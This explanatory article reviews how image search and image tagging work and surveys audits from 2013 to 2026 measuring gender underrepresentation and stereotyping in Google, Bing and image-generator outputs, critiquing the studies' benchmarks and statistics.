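# Gender bias in image tagging and image search, and how users perceive it

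## What are image search and image tagging, and what does gender bias mean in them?

Image search takes a text query and returns a ranked set of pictures. Image tagging takes a picture and returns words that describe it, which most services call tags or labels. Both select only a small fraction of the possible results, since the web holds a huge number of photographs of police officers, for example, and hundreds of descriptions can be true of a single photograph. Gender bias in this field means a systematic difference in how these selections treat women and men.

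A user who needs a picture of a construction worker for a business presentation might type "construction worker" into Google Images and pick a photograph from the first few rows of the grid, or result set. The query doesn't mention gender, but the share of women among the people shown in the result set may differ from the share on real building sites. Systematic measurement of such result sets began with *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015), by Kay, Matuszek and Munson.

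In *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems*, Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues (2020) sent official portraits of members of the US Congress to Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image tagger. For Congresswoman Lucille Roybal-Allard, it returned "smiling", "television presenter" and "black hair". For Senator Steve Daines, it returned "official", "businessperson" and "spokesperson". Two portraits can't establish how a tagger behaves in general, but they illustrate the kind of difference in labels that a researcher might count.

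### How image search finds and ranks pictures

Before anyone types a query, a search company's software visits web pages, collects the pictures on them and stores what it can find out about each one. Much of this information comes from text. Google tells website owners that it uses captions, image titles and the content of the page around a picture, and that even the file name offers "very light clues". The most important written attribute is the alternative text, or alt text, a description that the page's author attaches for people who cannot see the picture. Google combines all this with computer vision, software that analyses the picture itself. So a photograph of a woman in a hard hat has a better chance of appearing in results for "construction worker" if it is in an article about site safety than in a catalogue of party costumes.

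A second method needs no caption at all. Developers train a vision-language model on pictures and text together, and the model then turns any picture or phrase into a long list of numbers, called a vector or embedding. One can think of the list as a position in a space with many dimensions. OpenSearch, a search software project, illustrates the idea with two pictures of dogs, whose vectors lie close to each other and far from those of a person or a car. Text and pictures share one space, as Elastic's *Multimodal search* explains, and that is why a typed query can match a photograph directly. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the query's vector *q* and the picture's vector *v*:

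similarity(*q*, *v*) = (*q* · *v*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The software scores each candidate picture by its similarity to the query and sorts the pictures by score. In an example from Hugging Face's *Multimodal Embedding & Reranker Models with Sentence Transformers*, the query "Find me a photo of a vehicle parked near a building" scores 0.39 against a picture of a car and 0.15 against a picture of a bee. A query about a pollinating insect scores 0.12 against the car and 0.49 against the bee. The score can depend on anything in the picture, so two photographs that differ only in the nurse's gender can receive different scores for the query "nurse", even though the word doesn't specify a gender.

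The third ingredient is the behavior of earlier users. *Fairness in Image Search* (2023) describes a simple version in which a statistical model learns from the pictures people clicked for a query and predicts how many clicks other pictures would attract. The engine then adds a weighted form of that prediction to the original ranking score. Clicks are a more direct signal here than in text search because users see at least a thumbnail of the picture before clicking, but they are also scarce for the same reason. In *Constructing an Interaction Behavior Model for Web Image Search* (2018), Xie, Zhang and colleagues found no click in about 62% of sessions in a commercial image search engine's log, while cursor hovers outnumbered clicks by roughly twenty to one. In laboratory eye-tracking data, people hovered over 39% of the relevant pictures they looked at and clicked on 7%. Hovering is therefore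 a useful extra signal, and O'Hare, He and colleagues at Yahoo proposed ranking features based on hovers, enlarged previews and visits to the page a picture came from.

How heavily Google weighs such behaviour within image search is not public, but the antitrust case against the company produced evidence about a related system. *Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard* (Oard, 2023) quotes Google's own expert on Glue, which aggregates clicks, hovers, scrolls and swipes to determine whether and where a feature such as a block of pictures appears on the main results page. In one internal example, a fast version of Glue would suppress the picture block for the query "nice pictures" on the day of the attack in the French city of Nice, because users wanted news. This evidence doesn't show how Google orders the pictures inside the block.

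### How a tagger arrives at a short list of labels

Developers train a tagger on labeled pictures. ImageNet, a widely used collection, links more than 14 million pictures from the internet to categories from a dictionary-like database of English. From these examples, the tagger learns which visual patterns go with which words. Given a new picture, it computes a confidence score for the labels in its vocabulary, and the service returns the labels that score above a threshold.

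In AWS's *DetectLabels*, the documentation for Amazon's tagger Rekognition, a seaside picture is labeled "lighthouse" with 98.5% confidence, "rock" with 79.2% and "sea" with 75.1%. The default threshold is 55%, so Rekognition returns all three labels. A developer who raised it to 80% would get only "lighthouse", even though the picture also shows rock and sea. A missing label is therefore weak evidence that something is not in the picture. Google Cloud Vision returned about five labels per picture in the sample of politicians' Twitter images that Schwemmer and colleagues checked.

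*Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes image tagging from object recognition by their aims. Object recognition aims to identify everything in an image, since a self-driving car has to detect every obstacle, whereas tagging aims to produce a short list of the things worth mentioning. Stereotypes can easily influence judgements about what is worth mentioning in a picture of a woman or a man.

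People use these systems in many places, often without knowing it. Tags let them search their own photo libraries for "beach" or "birthday", and help web search engines find pictures by content. Publishers and advertisers use image search to find pictures to license on stock-photo sites. Taggers also generate alt text for blind and low-vision users when no person has written any, and a blind user who hears "black hair, smiling" has no easy way to check what else the picture shows.

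What counts as image search has also changed. Stein and Rincon (2025), in *AI Mode can now help you search and explore visually*, describe a version of Google Search that answers a conversational request with pictures after running several queries in the background. Kellett (2026), in *Celebrating 25 years of visual search innovation*, announced a gallery for Google Images that adapts to each user's interests, and picture generation inside the AI summaries in Google Search. Some of the pictures searchers see are now AI-generated.

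### The kinds of gender bias

Most figures on gender bias in image search and tagging come from audits, studies in which researchers send chosen inputs to a system and measure its outputs. Auditors of commercial services can rarely see the training data or design decisions behind those outputs. They must also define what they are counting, and the definitions differ between search and tagging.

Underrepresentation means that a gender has a lower share of the results than of the benchmark, the standard the study compares the results with. If women hold half the jobs in an occupation but appear in only 40 of the first 100 pictures, the results underrepresent them. Stereotype exaggeration means that the results are skewed further toward a stereotype than reality is. For example, an occupation that is 75% male might look 85% male in the results.

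A single occupation of that sort is not enough to distinguish exaggeration from a general shortage of women, because a drop in the share of women from 25% to 15% fits both. In an occupation that is 75% female, exaggeration would raise the share of women, perhaps to 85%, while a general shortage would lower it, perhaps to 65%. An audit therefore needs many occupations, from nearly all-male to nearly all-female, and it may well find both patterns at once.

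With a tagger the picture is fixed and the words vary. Schwemmer and colleagues distinguish bias in identification from bias in content. Bias in identification means that the tagger detects people of one gender less often than people of another: say it finds a person in 90 of 100 portraits of men and in 80 of 100 portraits of women. Bias in content means that it returns different kinds of labels for women and men whose pictures show the same things. If the women and men in a set of photographs wear suits equally often, an unbiased tagger returns "suit" equally often for both. In symbols, for any label and any given content,

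P(label | content, woman) = P(label | content, man)

The definition compares images with the same content, so a tagger that returns "necktie" only for men does not count as biased if no woman in the set wears one. A tagger can be biased even if all its tags are accurate. For example, it could return "brown hair" for every brown-haired woman and for no brown-haired man. The definition is hard to apply when observers disagree about the content. Schwemmer and colleagues advise against using the label "smile" because people differ on whether a smirk counts.

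The labels given to women and men matter because people draw inferences from them. People judge one another mainly on two dimensions: warmth, which is about good intentions, and agency, also called competence, which is the ability to achieve goals. Common gender beliefs associate women with warmth and communal tasks, and cast them as less agentic and less competent than men. Neither "smiling" nor "official" is an insulting label, but the first relates to warmth and the second to agency. Search results with equal numbers of women and men can still reflect these beliefs if the men in the photographs point at the whiteboard and the women listen.

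Katzman and colleagues classify the damage from such patterns as representational harm, which is harm to a whole group's standing caused by how the group is depicted. They contrast it with allocational harm, where members of a group unfairly lose access to a job, a loan or a home. Experiments are needed to find out whether a given set of pictures changes what people believe about women and men.

### Why the benchmark is a value choice

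Suppose women make up 25% of an occupation, the public believes the figure is 35%, and women make up 30% of the people in a set of image results. The same results overrepresent women compared with the actual workforce, but underrepresent them slightly compared with what the public believes and far more compared with an equal split.

Anyone can look up workforce share, and it suits a user who wants to know what an occupation is like. But the figures belong to one country, while the search engine serves many. They also cover only jobs, and not all of those. Kay and colleagues could match 96 categories in the US labour statistics to plain search terms, after dropping entries such as "Miscellaneous media and communication workers" and trades with gendered names, like tailor and seamstress. And if discrimination helped to keep women out of an occupation, search results that match its workforce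 share present the outcome of that discrimination as a plain fact about the job.

An equal split can be applied to any query, including "intelligent person", for which no workforce statistics exist. According to Katzman and colleagues, it is also the usual reference point for researchers who examine training data. Its defenders can argue that a girl who looks up "engineer" should find people like herself. But for a trade with hardly any women, an equal split misrepresents the world, and Kay and colleagues note that it leaves fewer typical examples for users who want one. Using public expectation as the standard avoids that problem, since the results match what users are likely to consider good. However, any stereotype the public holds then becomes part of the standard, so a search engine can meet it by repeating the stereotype.

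Kay and colleagues describe exaggerated, realistic and balanced results as possible designs but decline to choose among them. That seems appropriate for a measurement study, because counting pictures can't show which aim is right. Readers therefore learn little from a claim that results are "biased" unless they know what the researchers compared those results with.

### Perceived gender and its limits

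An auditor looking at a stranger's photograph does not know how that person identifies. Studies therefore record perceived gender, the gender that an observer or a system assigns. Kay and colleagues had three paid workers label each picture and kept the majority answer. They used only two gender categories because the labour statistics have only two, and most later comparisons with a workforce share are limited in the same way.

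Perceived gender does not reliably indicate a person's gender identity, but it is the right thing to measure for some purposes. Users who glance at a grid of pictures also judge gender by hair, clothes and faces, and stereotypes attach to those cues. But stereotypes can affect the labelling too. Many pictures in the search for "firefighter" were dark silhouettes in uniform, and some workers still labelled them male, so Kay and colleagues dropped the term. They also chose not to ask workers whether the person in a picture was, for instance, the hairdresser or the client, because the answer might depend on who the worker thinks can be a hairdresser.

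Software has the same problem, with less room for doubt. AWS's documentation page *Gender* says that Amazon Rekognition predicts "male" or "female" from the look of a face, and warns that it might classify a male actor in a long-haired wig and earrings as female. Neither label is correct for a non-binary person. Scheuerman (2019) objects more generally that these systems turn age, race and gender into computable categories without any input from the person concerned. In 2020, Google stopped returning "man" and "woman" as labels in Cloud Vision. According to VentureBeat's *Google Cloud AI removes gender labels from Cloud Vision API*, its stated reason was that "a person's gender cannot be inferred by appearance". The change spares people a wrong gender label, but the other labels can still differ between women and men, and an auditor who wants to check for this must now get the gender from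 another source.

### Four questions about users

Writing on this subject often fails to distinguish between noticing bias in search results, objecting to it, being open to its influence, and acting to correct it. Any of these can occur without the others. One user may see that nine of ten pictures for "engineer" show men and think that this is simply what engineering looks like. Another may scroll past the same pictures without thinking about gender and come away with a lower estimate of how many engineers are women. A third may object strongly but take the first picture because they have only two minutes to finish a slide. A fourth may search for "female engineer" without objecting to the original results, because their slide is about a particular woman.

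Each question needs its own kind of evidence. To learn whether people notice bias, a researcher has to ask what they saw, preferably before mentioning gender. To learn whether they object, the researcher has to ask whether the results seem fair. Influence is measured by comparing the beliefs or decisions of people who saw different pictures, whether or not they were aware of a pattern. Correction can be observed only in behaviour. Kay and colleagues, for example, asked participants to rate the quality of a result set, choose one picture for a presentation and, separately, estimate the share of women in the occupation. The estimate is relevant to influence. The rating comes nearest to measuring objection, but a low rating may only mean that the photographs were ugly. The choice of a picture is behaviour, and if a search engine learns from clicks, a user who picks the stereotypical photograph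 makes it more likely to rank high for the next user.

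## Do image search results show women and men in realistic proportions?

On average, women have made up a somewhat smaller share of the people in Google's image results for occupations than of the workers in those occupations. Four audits between 2013 and about 2020 found a gap of 3.5 to 8 percentage points compared with US workforce statistics. In individual occupations, women can be underrepresented or overrepresented by much more. It is less certain whether the results also exaggerate stereotypes, and the findings of two of the audits appear to conflict on this.

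### Google Images in July 2013

Between July 26 and 29, 2013, Kay and colleagues downloaded the top 100 Google Images results for each of the 96 occupations they had matched to US labour statistics. More than half of the occupations then failed their checks. "Dishwasher" mostly returned machines, and "baker" returned many people with the surname Baker. "Hairdresser" returned many pictures of a hairdresser with a client, which made it hard to tell whose gender a label referred to.

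The filtering left 45 occupations. Because such heavy filtering could easily distort a sample, the researchers compared these with all 535 occupations in the official statistics and found no significant difference in the distribution of women's share (p = 0.765). The sample may still be unrepresentative in how occupations are pictured, because those usually photographed with clients or patients were likely to be filtered out.

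The researchers wanted to know whether the results exaggerated stereotypes, and they approached this by fitting two curves to the same data. Let *w* be women's share of the workforce in an occupation and *s* their share of the search results. The logit of a share is the logarithm of its odds, ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)). The two models are then:

Non-stereotyped: logit(*s*) = *a* + *b* · logit(*w*)

Stereotyped: logit(*s*) = *a* + *b* · *w*

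On a graph of *s* against *w*, realistic results lie on the diagonal. The non-stereotyped model gives this diagonal when *a* is 0 and *b* is 1. The stereotyped model always gives an S-shaped curve. If the curve is steep enough, it runs below the diagonal for most male-dominated occupations and above it for most female-dominated ones, which means the results exaggerate the real gender imbalance in those occupations.

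The S-curve seemed to fit better by eye. Vuong's test, which compares how closely two models fit the same data, also favoured it, but the result missed the usual 0.05 cut-off (z = 1.55, one-sided p = 0.06). A two-sided test, which allows for either model fitting better, would give a p-value of about 0.12.

The comparison is also less clear-cut than the models' names suggest, because the non-stereotyped equation can produce exaggeration too. With *a* at 0 and *b* at 1.5, it predicts about 16% women in the image results for an occupation with 25% women. A better fit for the S-curve is therefore only indirect evidence of exaggeration. Kay and colleagues describe their finding as "some evidence", which is about the strongest claim the data support.

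Their evidence for a general shortage of women is firmer. They adjusted the stereotyped model so that its intercept described an occupation with exactly 50% women. Results that favoured neither gender would give an intercept of 0. The estimate was −0.26, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.45 to −0.07. Since the model works in log odds, it takes two steps to turn this into a percentage:

odds = e^(−0.26) ≈ 0.77

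share of women = 0.77 / (1 + 0.77) ≈ 43.5%

In occupations where half the workers are women, the model predicts about 77 women for every 100 men in the pictures, which makes the share of women about 43.5%. The paper gives this share as "about 45%", which is slightly high. Converting the ends of the confidence interval in the same way gives 38.9% and 48.2%, the range that the paper reports.

If both tendencies are real, they add up in male-dominated occupations, where search results overstate men's share, and roughly cancel out in female-dominated ones such as nursing, where women's share stays close to the true figure. In one of the larger gaps in the data, women were 11% of the people in the top 100 results for "CEO" but 27% of CEOs in the United States (Langston, 2015).

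### Pew's audit of 2018

Five years later the Pew Research Center, a US research organisation, ran a similar audit on more than twice as many occupations. Lam, Broderick and colleagues (2018), in *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches*, collected over 10,000 images for 105 occupations between July 7 and September 13, 2018. They started from 239 job titles and kept those where most pictures showed someone doing the job. They dropped "physical therapist" because most of its pictures showed people receiving care. A machine vision model then labelled each person in the remaining pictures as male or female.

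Women made up 40% of the people in the image search results but 46% of the workers in these jobs, according to 2017 labour statistics. The results underrepresented women in 57% of the jobs, overrepresented them in 42%, and matched the workforce exactly for pharmacists.

Individual searches were often off by much more than the six-point average, and only 16% came within five points of the workforce share. Women's share was 33 points too low on average in the ten jobs with the largest shortfalls, and 12 points too low in the other 50 jobs where the results underrepresented women. The results for "chief executive" had changed little since 2013, with women making up 10% of the people shown but 28% of actual chief executives. For "general manager" the figures were 15% and 34%. Valley News, a newspaper that covered the audit, listed bartender, probation officer and medical scientist as jobs in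 which women outnumber men but men dominated the search results.

Lam and colleagues also looked at rank order, because users pay most attention to the top of the page. On average, the first picture containing a woman appeared at position 3.7 and the first containing a man at position 2.0. Some of this difference arises simply because fewer pictures show women. If 10 of 100 pictures show women and the order is random, the first woman will appear around ninth place on average, and the first man at or near the top. The same problem affects the audit's own example, "head cook", where the first woman was in fifth place and the first man in first. Those results slightly overrepresented women relative to their share of the workforce, but women could still have been a minority of the people shown.

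Average position is a better measure because it doesn't depend on how many women appear in the results. Lam and colleagues report that pictures of women tended to appear lower by this measure too. This suggests that image search ranks women lower in addition to showing too few of them.

In a companion analysis of 18 countries and 12 languages, the first woman appeared at about position 16 for "CEO" and 13 for "professor", while the first man appeared at about position 2 for both. For "housekeeper" and "customer service representative", women appeared first. The team had no comparable workforce figures for all these countries, so the analysis can't show whether women were over- or underrepresented in any of them.

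### Do the results exaggerate stereotypes?

One of Pew's findings seems to contradict the 2013 study. In 38% of the 105 jobs, at least 80% of the workers are of one gender, but only 21% of the sets of image results were that lopsided. Women are 2% of plumbers, 5% of machinists and 6% of truck drivers in the United States, but they were 9%, 11% and 15% of the people in the pictures. If image search exaggerated stereotypes, the results should have been more lopsided than the actual workforce.

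Much of the conflict may come from how the two teams counted. Kay and colleagues wanted pictures that showed people of only one gender, and dropped occupations where most pictures showed both women and men. Lam and colleagues counted everyone in every picture. They had checked that most pictures for a job showed the worker, but they also counted any customers or coworkers in those pictures.

Suppose a search returns 100 pictures, each of one male plumber, and ten of them also show a female customer. Counting every person gives ten women among 110 people, or 9%, even though none of the plumbers are women. Counting only the pictures that show a single gender gives no women at all.

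Labelling errors can have the same effect. Pew's model was 95% accurate on its test faces but 88% accurate on 996 real search results. Errors matter most where one gender is rare, because there are many more people of the other gender to mislabel. If the model mislabelled 12% of women and 12% of men, and nobody corrected for this, a result set that was really 80% male would appear to be about 73% male and would no longer count as predominantly male. A set would have to be nearly 90% male to pass the 80% threshold. Real errors are rarely so even and could have leaned toward one gender, but they are clearly large enough to matter here.

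There is also a mathematical reason why both findings could be true. Pew counted the result sets beyond a threshold, whereas Kay and colleagues fitted a curve to all the occupations at once, and an S-curve of their type never reaches 0% or 100%. Take a version with a steepness of 6 and no general bias toward either gender:

logit(*s*) = 6 · (*w* − 0.5)

A single curve could exaggerate stereotypes in moderately male jobs and soften them in almost entirely male ones. This curve puts women at 18% of the pictures where they are 25% of the workers, but at 5% where they are 2% of the workers. Pew's plumbers and truck drivers are among the almost entirely male jobs.

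The two audits also used different occupations, and Google may have changed its ranking between 2013 and 2018. Separating these explanations would require relabelling both sets of pictures by one method. The evidence so far that image search generally exaggerates stereotypes comes from a test that was not statistically significant, and Pew's contrary finding may be largely due to its method. Both teams found that women were underrepresented, as have later audits.

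### Two larger audits around 2020

*An Image of Society* (Metaxa et al., 2021) repeated the comparison with the US workforce of 2020. It found that women make up 42% of the people in search results for an occupation where they hold 50% of the jobs. People of colour had a larger relative shortfall, making up 16% of the people shown for an occupation where they hold 22% of the jobs.

The researchers also compared their gender figures with those of Kay and colleagues and found "little improvement in the last half-decade". The interval is longer than that, because the earlier pictures date from July 2013. The newer estimate of 42% lies well inside the earlier confidence interval of 38.9% to 48.2%, so the two estimates are consistent with no change and can't show a decline either.

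The largest audit, *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024), covered all 3,495 social categories in WordNet, a database of English words. These included occupations such as "doctor" and "carpenter", but also categories such as "neighbour" and "friend". In August 2020, the team collected the top 100 Google Images results for each category, using new accounts with no search history on servers in New York. Three online workers labelled the gender of each face, and the team used the majority answer. Repeat searches from Amsterdam, Bangalore, Frankfurt, Singapore and Toronto gave similar results.

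The paper places each category on a scale from −1, where every face is female, to 1, where every face is male. Equal numbers give 0. A score converts to an ordinary percentage like this:

share of women = (1 − score) / 2

For the 685 occupations that the team could match to 2019 US labour statistics, women were 46% of the workforce and 42.5% of the faces in the images. The male skew on the paper's scale nearly doubles, from an average of 0.08 in the workforce to 0.15 in the images, but women's share differs by only 3.5 percentage points.

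The "amplify" in the title refers mainly to a comparison with text. Guilbeault and colleagues used a language model trained on more than 100 billion words of Google News from 2013 to measure how closely each category's name was associated with words for women and for men. Across the 2,986 categories with both kinds of data, the average gender association was 0.03 in text and 0.14 in images. Female-typed categories were also more female in images than in text, and male-typed categories were more male.

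This makes sense, since a photograph of a doctor usually shows gender, while a sentence about one can leave it out. But an image score is a proportion of faces, while a text score is an index of word association that the team rescaled so that the most female category scored −1 and the most male scored 1. The researchers report that they reached the same conclusion with other ways of scaling the text and with newer text from 2021 to 2023. Still, because the two scores are different kinds of quantity, the claim that male bias is "more than four times stronger" in images shouldn't be taken as a literal ratio.

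Their third comparison was with public opinion, measured by a panel of 2,500 people who rated on the same scale which gender they associated with each category. Google's images were on average only 0.025 more male than the panel's ratings, while the news text was 0.084 less male. Someone who takes public expectation as the benchmark could instead conclude that image search in August 2020 was almost unbiased on average.

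The four audits give similar answers when the workforce is the benchmark:

| Audit | Date | Women in the workforce | Women in the images | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kay and colleagues | Images from July 2013 | 50% | 43.5% | 6.5 |
| Lam and colleagues | Images from July to September 2018 | 46% | 40% | 6 |
| Metaxa and colleagues | Workforce data from 2020 | 50% | 42% | 8 |
| Guilbeault and colleagues | Images from August 2020 | 46% | 42.5% | 3.5 |

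The rows with 50% in the workforce column describe a balanced occupation, while the other two are averages over each audit's own sample of jobs, so the differences between the gaps are too small to show a trend. Some of the variation may come from the labelling. When Guilbeault and colleagues replaced their human labellers with a deep learning classifier, they measured a greater underrepresentation of women. If Pew's classifier had the same tendency, its six-point gap is a little too high.

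Results for a single query can improve while the general pattern stays the same. In a later test at the University of Washington, a search for "CEO" showed women and men in proportions in line with current statistics, but a search for "CEO United States" showed fewer women. An auditor who checks only well-known queries could easily underestimate the bias.

### Do people actually search for occupations?

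In all these audits, the researchers chose the queries. Gleason, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions in Pixels*, instead started from real users' searches. Between August and December 2020, a browser extension recorded 54,070 different Google and Bing image queries from several hundred US residents who had agreed to install it.

For 60% of these queries, fewer than a quarter of the pictures contained people. Many of the others named a particular person, such as a celebrity, so the query determined the person's gender. After removing these queries, sexual content, and queries with words such as "women" or "Black", the researchers had 1,481 open-ended queries about people, about 3% of the total. Fashion accounted for over 30% of those, and art, children and sports for 5% to 10% each. Typical examples are "tuxedo", "tattoo" and "stretching".

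The team collected the results in August 2022. Crowd workers labelled the perceived gender of the people in the top 15 results for a sample of 220 queries, because eye-tracking studies show that users look mostly at the first three rows. Both engines showed slightly more people who looked feminine than masculine, but neither difference was distinguishable from zero. So the open-ended searches as a whole did not show the shortage of women found in occupation results.

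This finding qualifies the occupation audits but doesn't overturn them. The sample included at most 20 queries from each category, which left wide margins of error. The 95% interval for the share of feminine-looking people ran from 19% to 48% in sports and from 46% to 83% in fashion. After the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, no category differed significantly from the 50.4% of the US population who are women. With intervals this wide, the study could not have detected a gap of four to eight percentage points within a category.

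An even total can also hide stereotypes. If sports results lean male and fashion results lean female, as the estimates suggest, the two largely cancel out in the average. The benchmark is also weaker here, because Gleason and colleagues had to use the general population for queries such as "tattoo".

Occupation queries are best understood as a test case, because they have an unusually good benchmark and concern a subject where stereotypes could do harm, but they don't represent everyday use. Adults in the sample rarely made them, but they may matter more than that suggests, since the sample included nobody under 18 and so would have missed a pupil looking up jobs for a school project.

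### Politics and history, 2023 to 2025

Recent audits have turned to politics, where official records give the exact proportion of women. For *Are Women Visible Enough Online?*, Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova searched Google Images in 56 countries in August 2023, using the name of the national parliament plus the word "person" in each country's main language. Women were 29.2% of the people shown for lower or single chambers, which is far below half but slightly above their average share of seats, 26.7%.

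For most parliamentary chambers, the share of women in the images did not differ significantly from their share of the membership. The images underrepresented women in 20 chambers, including the US Senate (by 5.8 points), and overrepresented them in 21. The team repeated the audit in March 2024 and found 22.5% women in the images for lower chambers. This is lower than in the first audit, but the repeat covered only 11 countries, so it is not evidence of a decline.

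For *Campaigning through the lens of Google*, Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova (2025) searched for the names of all 5,883 candidates in the 2023 Swiss federal elections, first on October 1 and again on October 17. Women made up 38.7% of the people in the pictures the first time and 39.1% the second, compared with 42.5% of the candidates on the official lists.

This gap of three to four points is close to what the occupation audits found, but it must have a different cause. Each candidate had a separate search, so Google could not leave women out by choosing men to represent the word "candidate". The gap came from the other people in the results. Searches for female candidates returned about as many men as women, while searches for male candidates returned significantly more men. Campaign photographs may explain a little of this, since women who ran on lists with more women also tended to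 appear in results with more women, though the correlation was weak (0.12).

In a third audit, *Invisible in Search?*, Makhortykh, Rohrbach and Sydorova (2025) searched for "Holocaust victim" and "Holocaust victims" from 35 locations, using local languages. They expected women to outnumber men among the adults in the results, because photographs and memorials have often used women and children to represent the victims. Instead, women were about 40% of the adults, and men were the majority in every country.

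The figure needs some caution because the researchers did not check which pictures showed victims and which showed perpetrators or present-day politicians at a ceremony. Extra men in either of the last two groups would lower women's share. The researchers also had no count of actual victims by gender, so the study shows a male majority in the images but not how far it differs from the gender split among victims. The three audits are also not fully independent, since one team ran them all and used Amazon Rekognition to label gender in each.

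### How image generators compare

Image generators make new pictures from a text prompt, and some of them are far more lopsided than any of these search results. In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI*, Kamali, Nasiri and Kamali (2026) gave the generator Midjourney the names of 67 occupations and got a man 82.1% of the time. They made only one picture per occupation with these prompts, so the result shows Midjourney's general tendency, not how it depicts any particular job.

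In *Newer Is Not Fairer* (September 2026), Gupta and Brown generated 100 pictures for each of 20 occupations with each of four versions of Stable Diffusion. Women's share of the pictures was 20 to 31 percentage points below their share of the 2023 US workforce, depending on the version. Even for occupations that women have traditionally held, 57.6% of the pictures showed men. The models underrepresented women in general rather than exaggerating stereotypes, and the gap was larger than any the search audits found.

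Other generators behave differently. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that the share of men in generated images was about 12 percentage points higher than in US labour statistics for stereotypically male professions, but close to those statistics for stereotypically female ones. *The Digital Mirror* (2025), which used Finnish job statistics, found that women were 48.4% of the people in Ideogram's images of gender-balanced occupations and 3.2% in DALL·E 3's.

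Even the direction of the bias varies between companies. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) reports a January 2026 test of two commercial image generators, which each made 1,600 pictures from prompts such as "a person" and "an individual". Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image produced women 93.7% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 produced men 70.6% of the time. A small change of wording could also reverse the result, as 72.5% of GPT Image 1.5's pictures showed women when the prompt was "someone".

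## How do search results portray the women and men they show?

In March 2021, a Google Images search for "person" returned about as many women as men, but the photographs of women showed more of the body and less of the face. An audit that only counted women and men would have missed this difference. Researchers have therefore also compared which character traits women and men illustrate, how professional they look, how old they are, and how often the pictures are sexual. In most of these comparisons the results tend to match stereotypes, but the evidence for some of the best-known findings is weaker than summaries of them suggest.

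### Character traits on Bing

Psychologists have long measured stereotypes by giving people a list of adjectives and asking which ones describe a given group. Otterbacher, Bates and Clough (2017), in *Competent Men and Warm Women*, adapted this method to a search engine. They took 68 adjectives that psychologists had developed in five countries to cover warmth and agency, and sent Bing queries such as "intelligent person" and "emotional person", as well as "person" alone. For each query, they requested 1,000 pictures from each of Bing's UK, US, India and South Africa markets.

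The searches produced about 270,000 pictures, so the researchers used software to identify the gender of the people shown. Clarifai, a commercial tagger, gave each picture 20 tags. The researchers kept pictures tagged "portrait", which usually meant a photograph and not a drawing, and this left about 300 per query. They then used LIWC, a word-counting program, to search the tags for female words such as "girl" and "mom" and male words such as "boy" and "dad". A photograph with only female words counted as showing women, and one with only male words as showing men. The rest, including mixed groups, counted as "other". Compared with human labels, the method was correct for 89% of the photographs it classified as showing women and 95% of those it classified as showing men, but it found only 60% of the photographs of women and 67% of those of men.

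In searches for "person", 42% of the photographs showed men and 18% showed women, and the gap was wider among the top-ranked results. A clustering algorithm sorted the trait queries into three groups by their mix of genders. For 41 of the 68 traits, the group was the same in all four markets.

| Result for the trait | Examples | Women | Men | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More men | ambitious, competent, intelligent, rational, lazy, gullible | 19% | 38% | 43% |
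| More women | emotional, expressive, sensitive, shy, warm, self-confident | 37% | 23% | 39% |
| Similar numbers | able, caring, competitive, friendly, helpful | 19% | 23% | 58% |

"Competent men and warm women" fairly summarizes only some rows of the list. Men also illustrated "lazy", "gullible" and "conceited", women also illustrated "self-confident" and "detached", and searches for "caring" and "affectionate" returned similar numbers of men and women.

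The first row is also almost the same as the result for "person" alone. Adding an adjective like "rational" did not, on average, make Bing's results more male, but adding one like "emotional" brought in more women. So Bing seems to have shown mostly men by default, and women more often when the query named certain traits.

The other 27 traits varied by market. "Creative", "dominant" and "energetic" returned more women in the US and India but more men in the UK and South Africa. Nearly 80% of the UK and South African pictures were identical, so agreement between those two markets is weak evidence of a general pattern.

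### Did Bing penalise competent women?

Backlash is a penalty for defying a stereotype, as when an employer marks down a woman for seeming too assertive. Otterbacher and colleagues looked for something similar in search results by checking whether the women who illustrated "competent" were shown less favourably than the men.

They inferred this from the tags on the UK photographs. For each photograph, they checked whether Clarifai's tags included any word from LIWC's power list, such as "success" or "superior", or from its sex list, which includes "love". They then compared each trait query with the query "person", separately for women and men.

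In search results for "person", 64% of the photographs of men had a power tag, compared with 35% of the photographs of women. For "competent person", the figures were 71% and 26%. Averaged over the 12 agentic traits in the analysis, the share was 71% for men, up from 64% for "person", and 28% for women, down from 35%. The difference between these two shifts was statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that there was a backlash against agentic women.

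Their own figures for warm traits, which fit the stereotype of women, make this doubtful. Women's share of power tags averaged 24% over the seven warm traits, lower than for agentic traits. If women were penalised for defying the stereotype, their share should be lower for agentic traits instead. Sexual tags don't show a penalty either, since they appeared on 35% of the photographs of women for "person" but on an average of 28% for agentic traits. The data better support a simpler inequality, in which agentic adjectives brought up more powerful-looking men but not more powerful-looking women.

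The tagger could also be biased. If Clarifai returned "success" more readily for a man at a desk than for a woman at the same desk, the difference would appear to come from Bing. Comparing each query with "person" removes any tagger bias that is constant across pictures, but not bias that arises mainly in certain scenes, such as offices. Otterbacher and colleagues acknowledge that their tools may have introduced bias.

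### The "sexy construction worker problem"

Human raters avoid that problem but bring their own stereotypes. In the second study of their 2015 paper, Kay and colleagues took the top eight pictures of women and the top eight of men for each occupation. At least three paid workers rated each picture on eight adjectives: attractive, provocative, sexy, professional, competent, inappropriate, trustworthy and weird. A pilot had asked people to supply five adjectives of their own, which proved too difficult.

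In Kay and colleagues' study, raters found pictures of a gender more professional, competent and trustworthy (p < 0.0001 for each) when that gender made up a larger share of the occupation. They also found those pictures less inappropriate and less provocative. Kay and colleagues describe the differences as slight. Their analysis had already removed any average difference between ratings of women and of men, so the finding doesn't mean that women looked less professional overall.

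There are two possible reasons. The raters may have been biased, and marked down good photographs of female builders because the women didn't match their idea of a builder. Or the photographs themselves may have been worse. Kay and colleagues had noticed that the women in their results for "construction worker" tended to be sexualised caricatures who almost certainly did not work in construction, which they called the "sexy construction worker problem". A rater would be right to call such a picture unprofessional.

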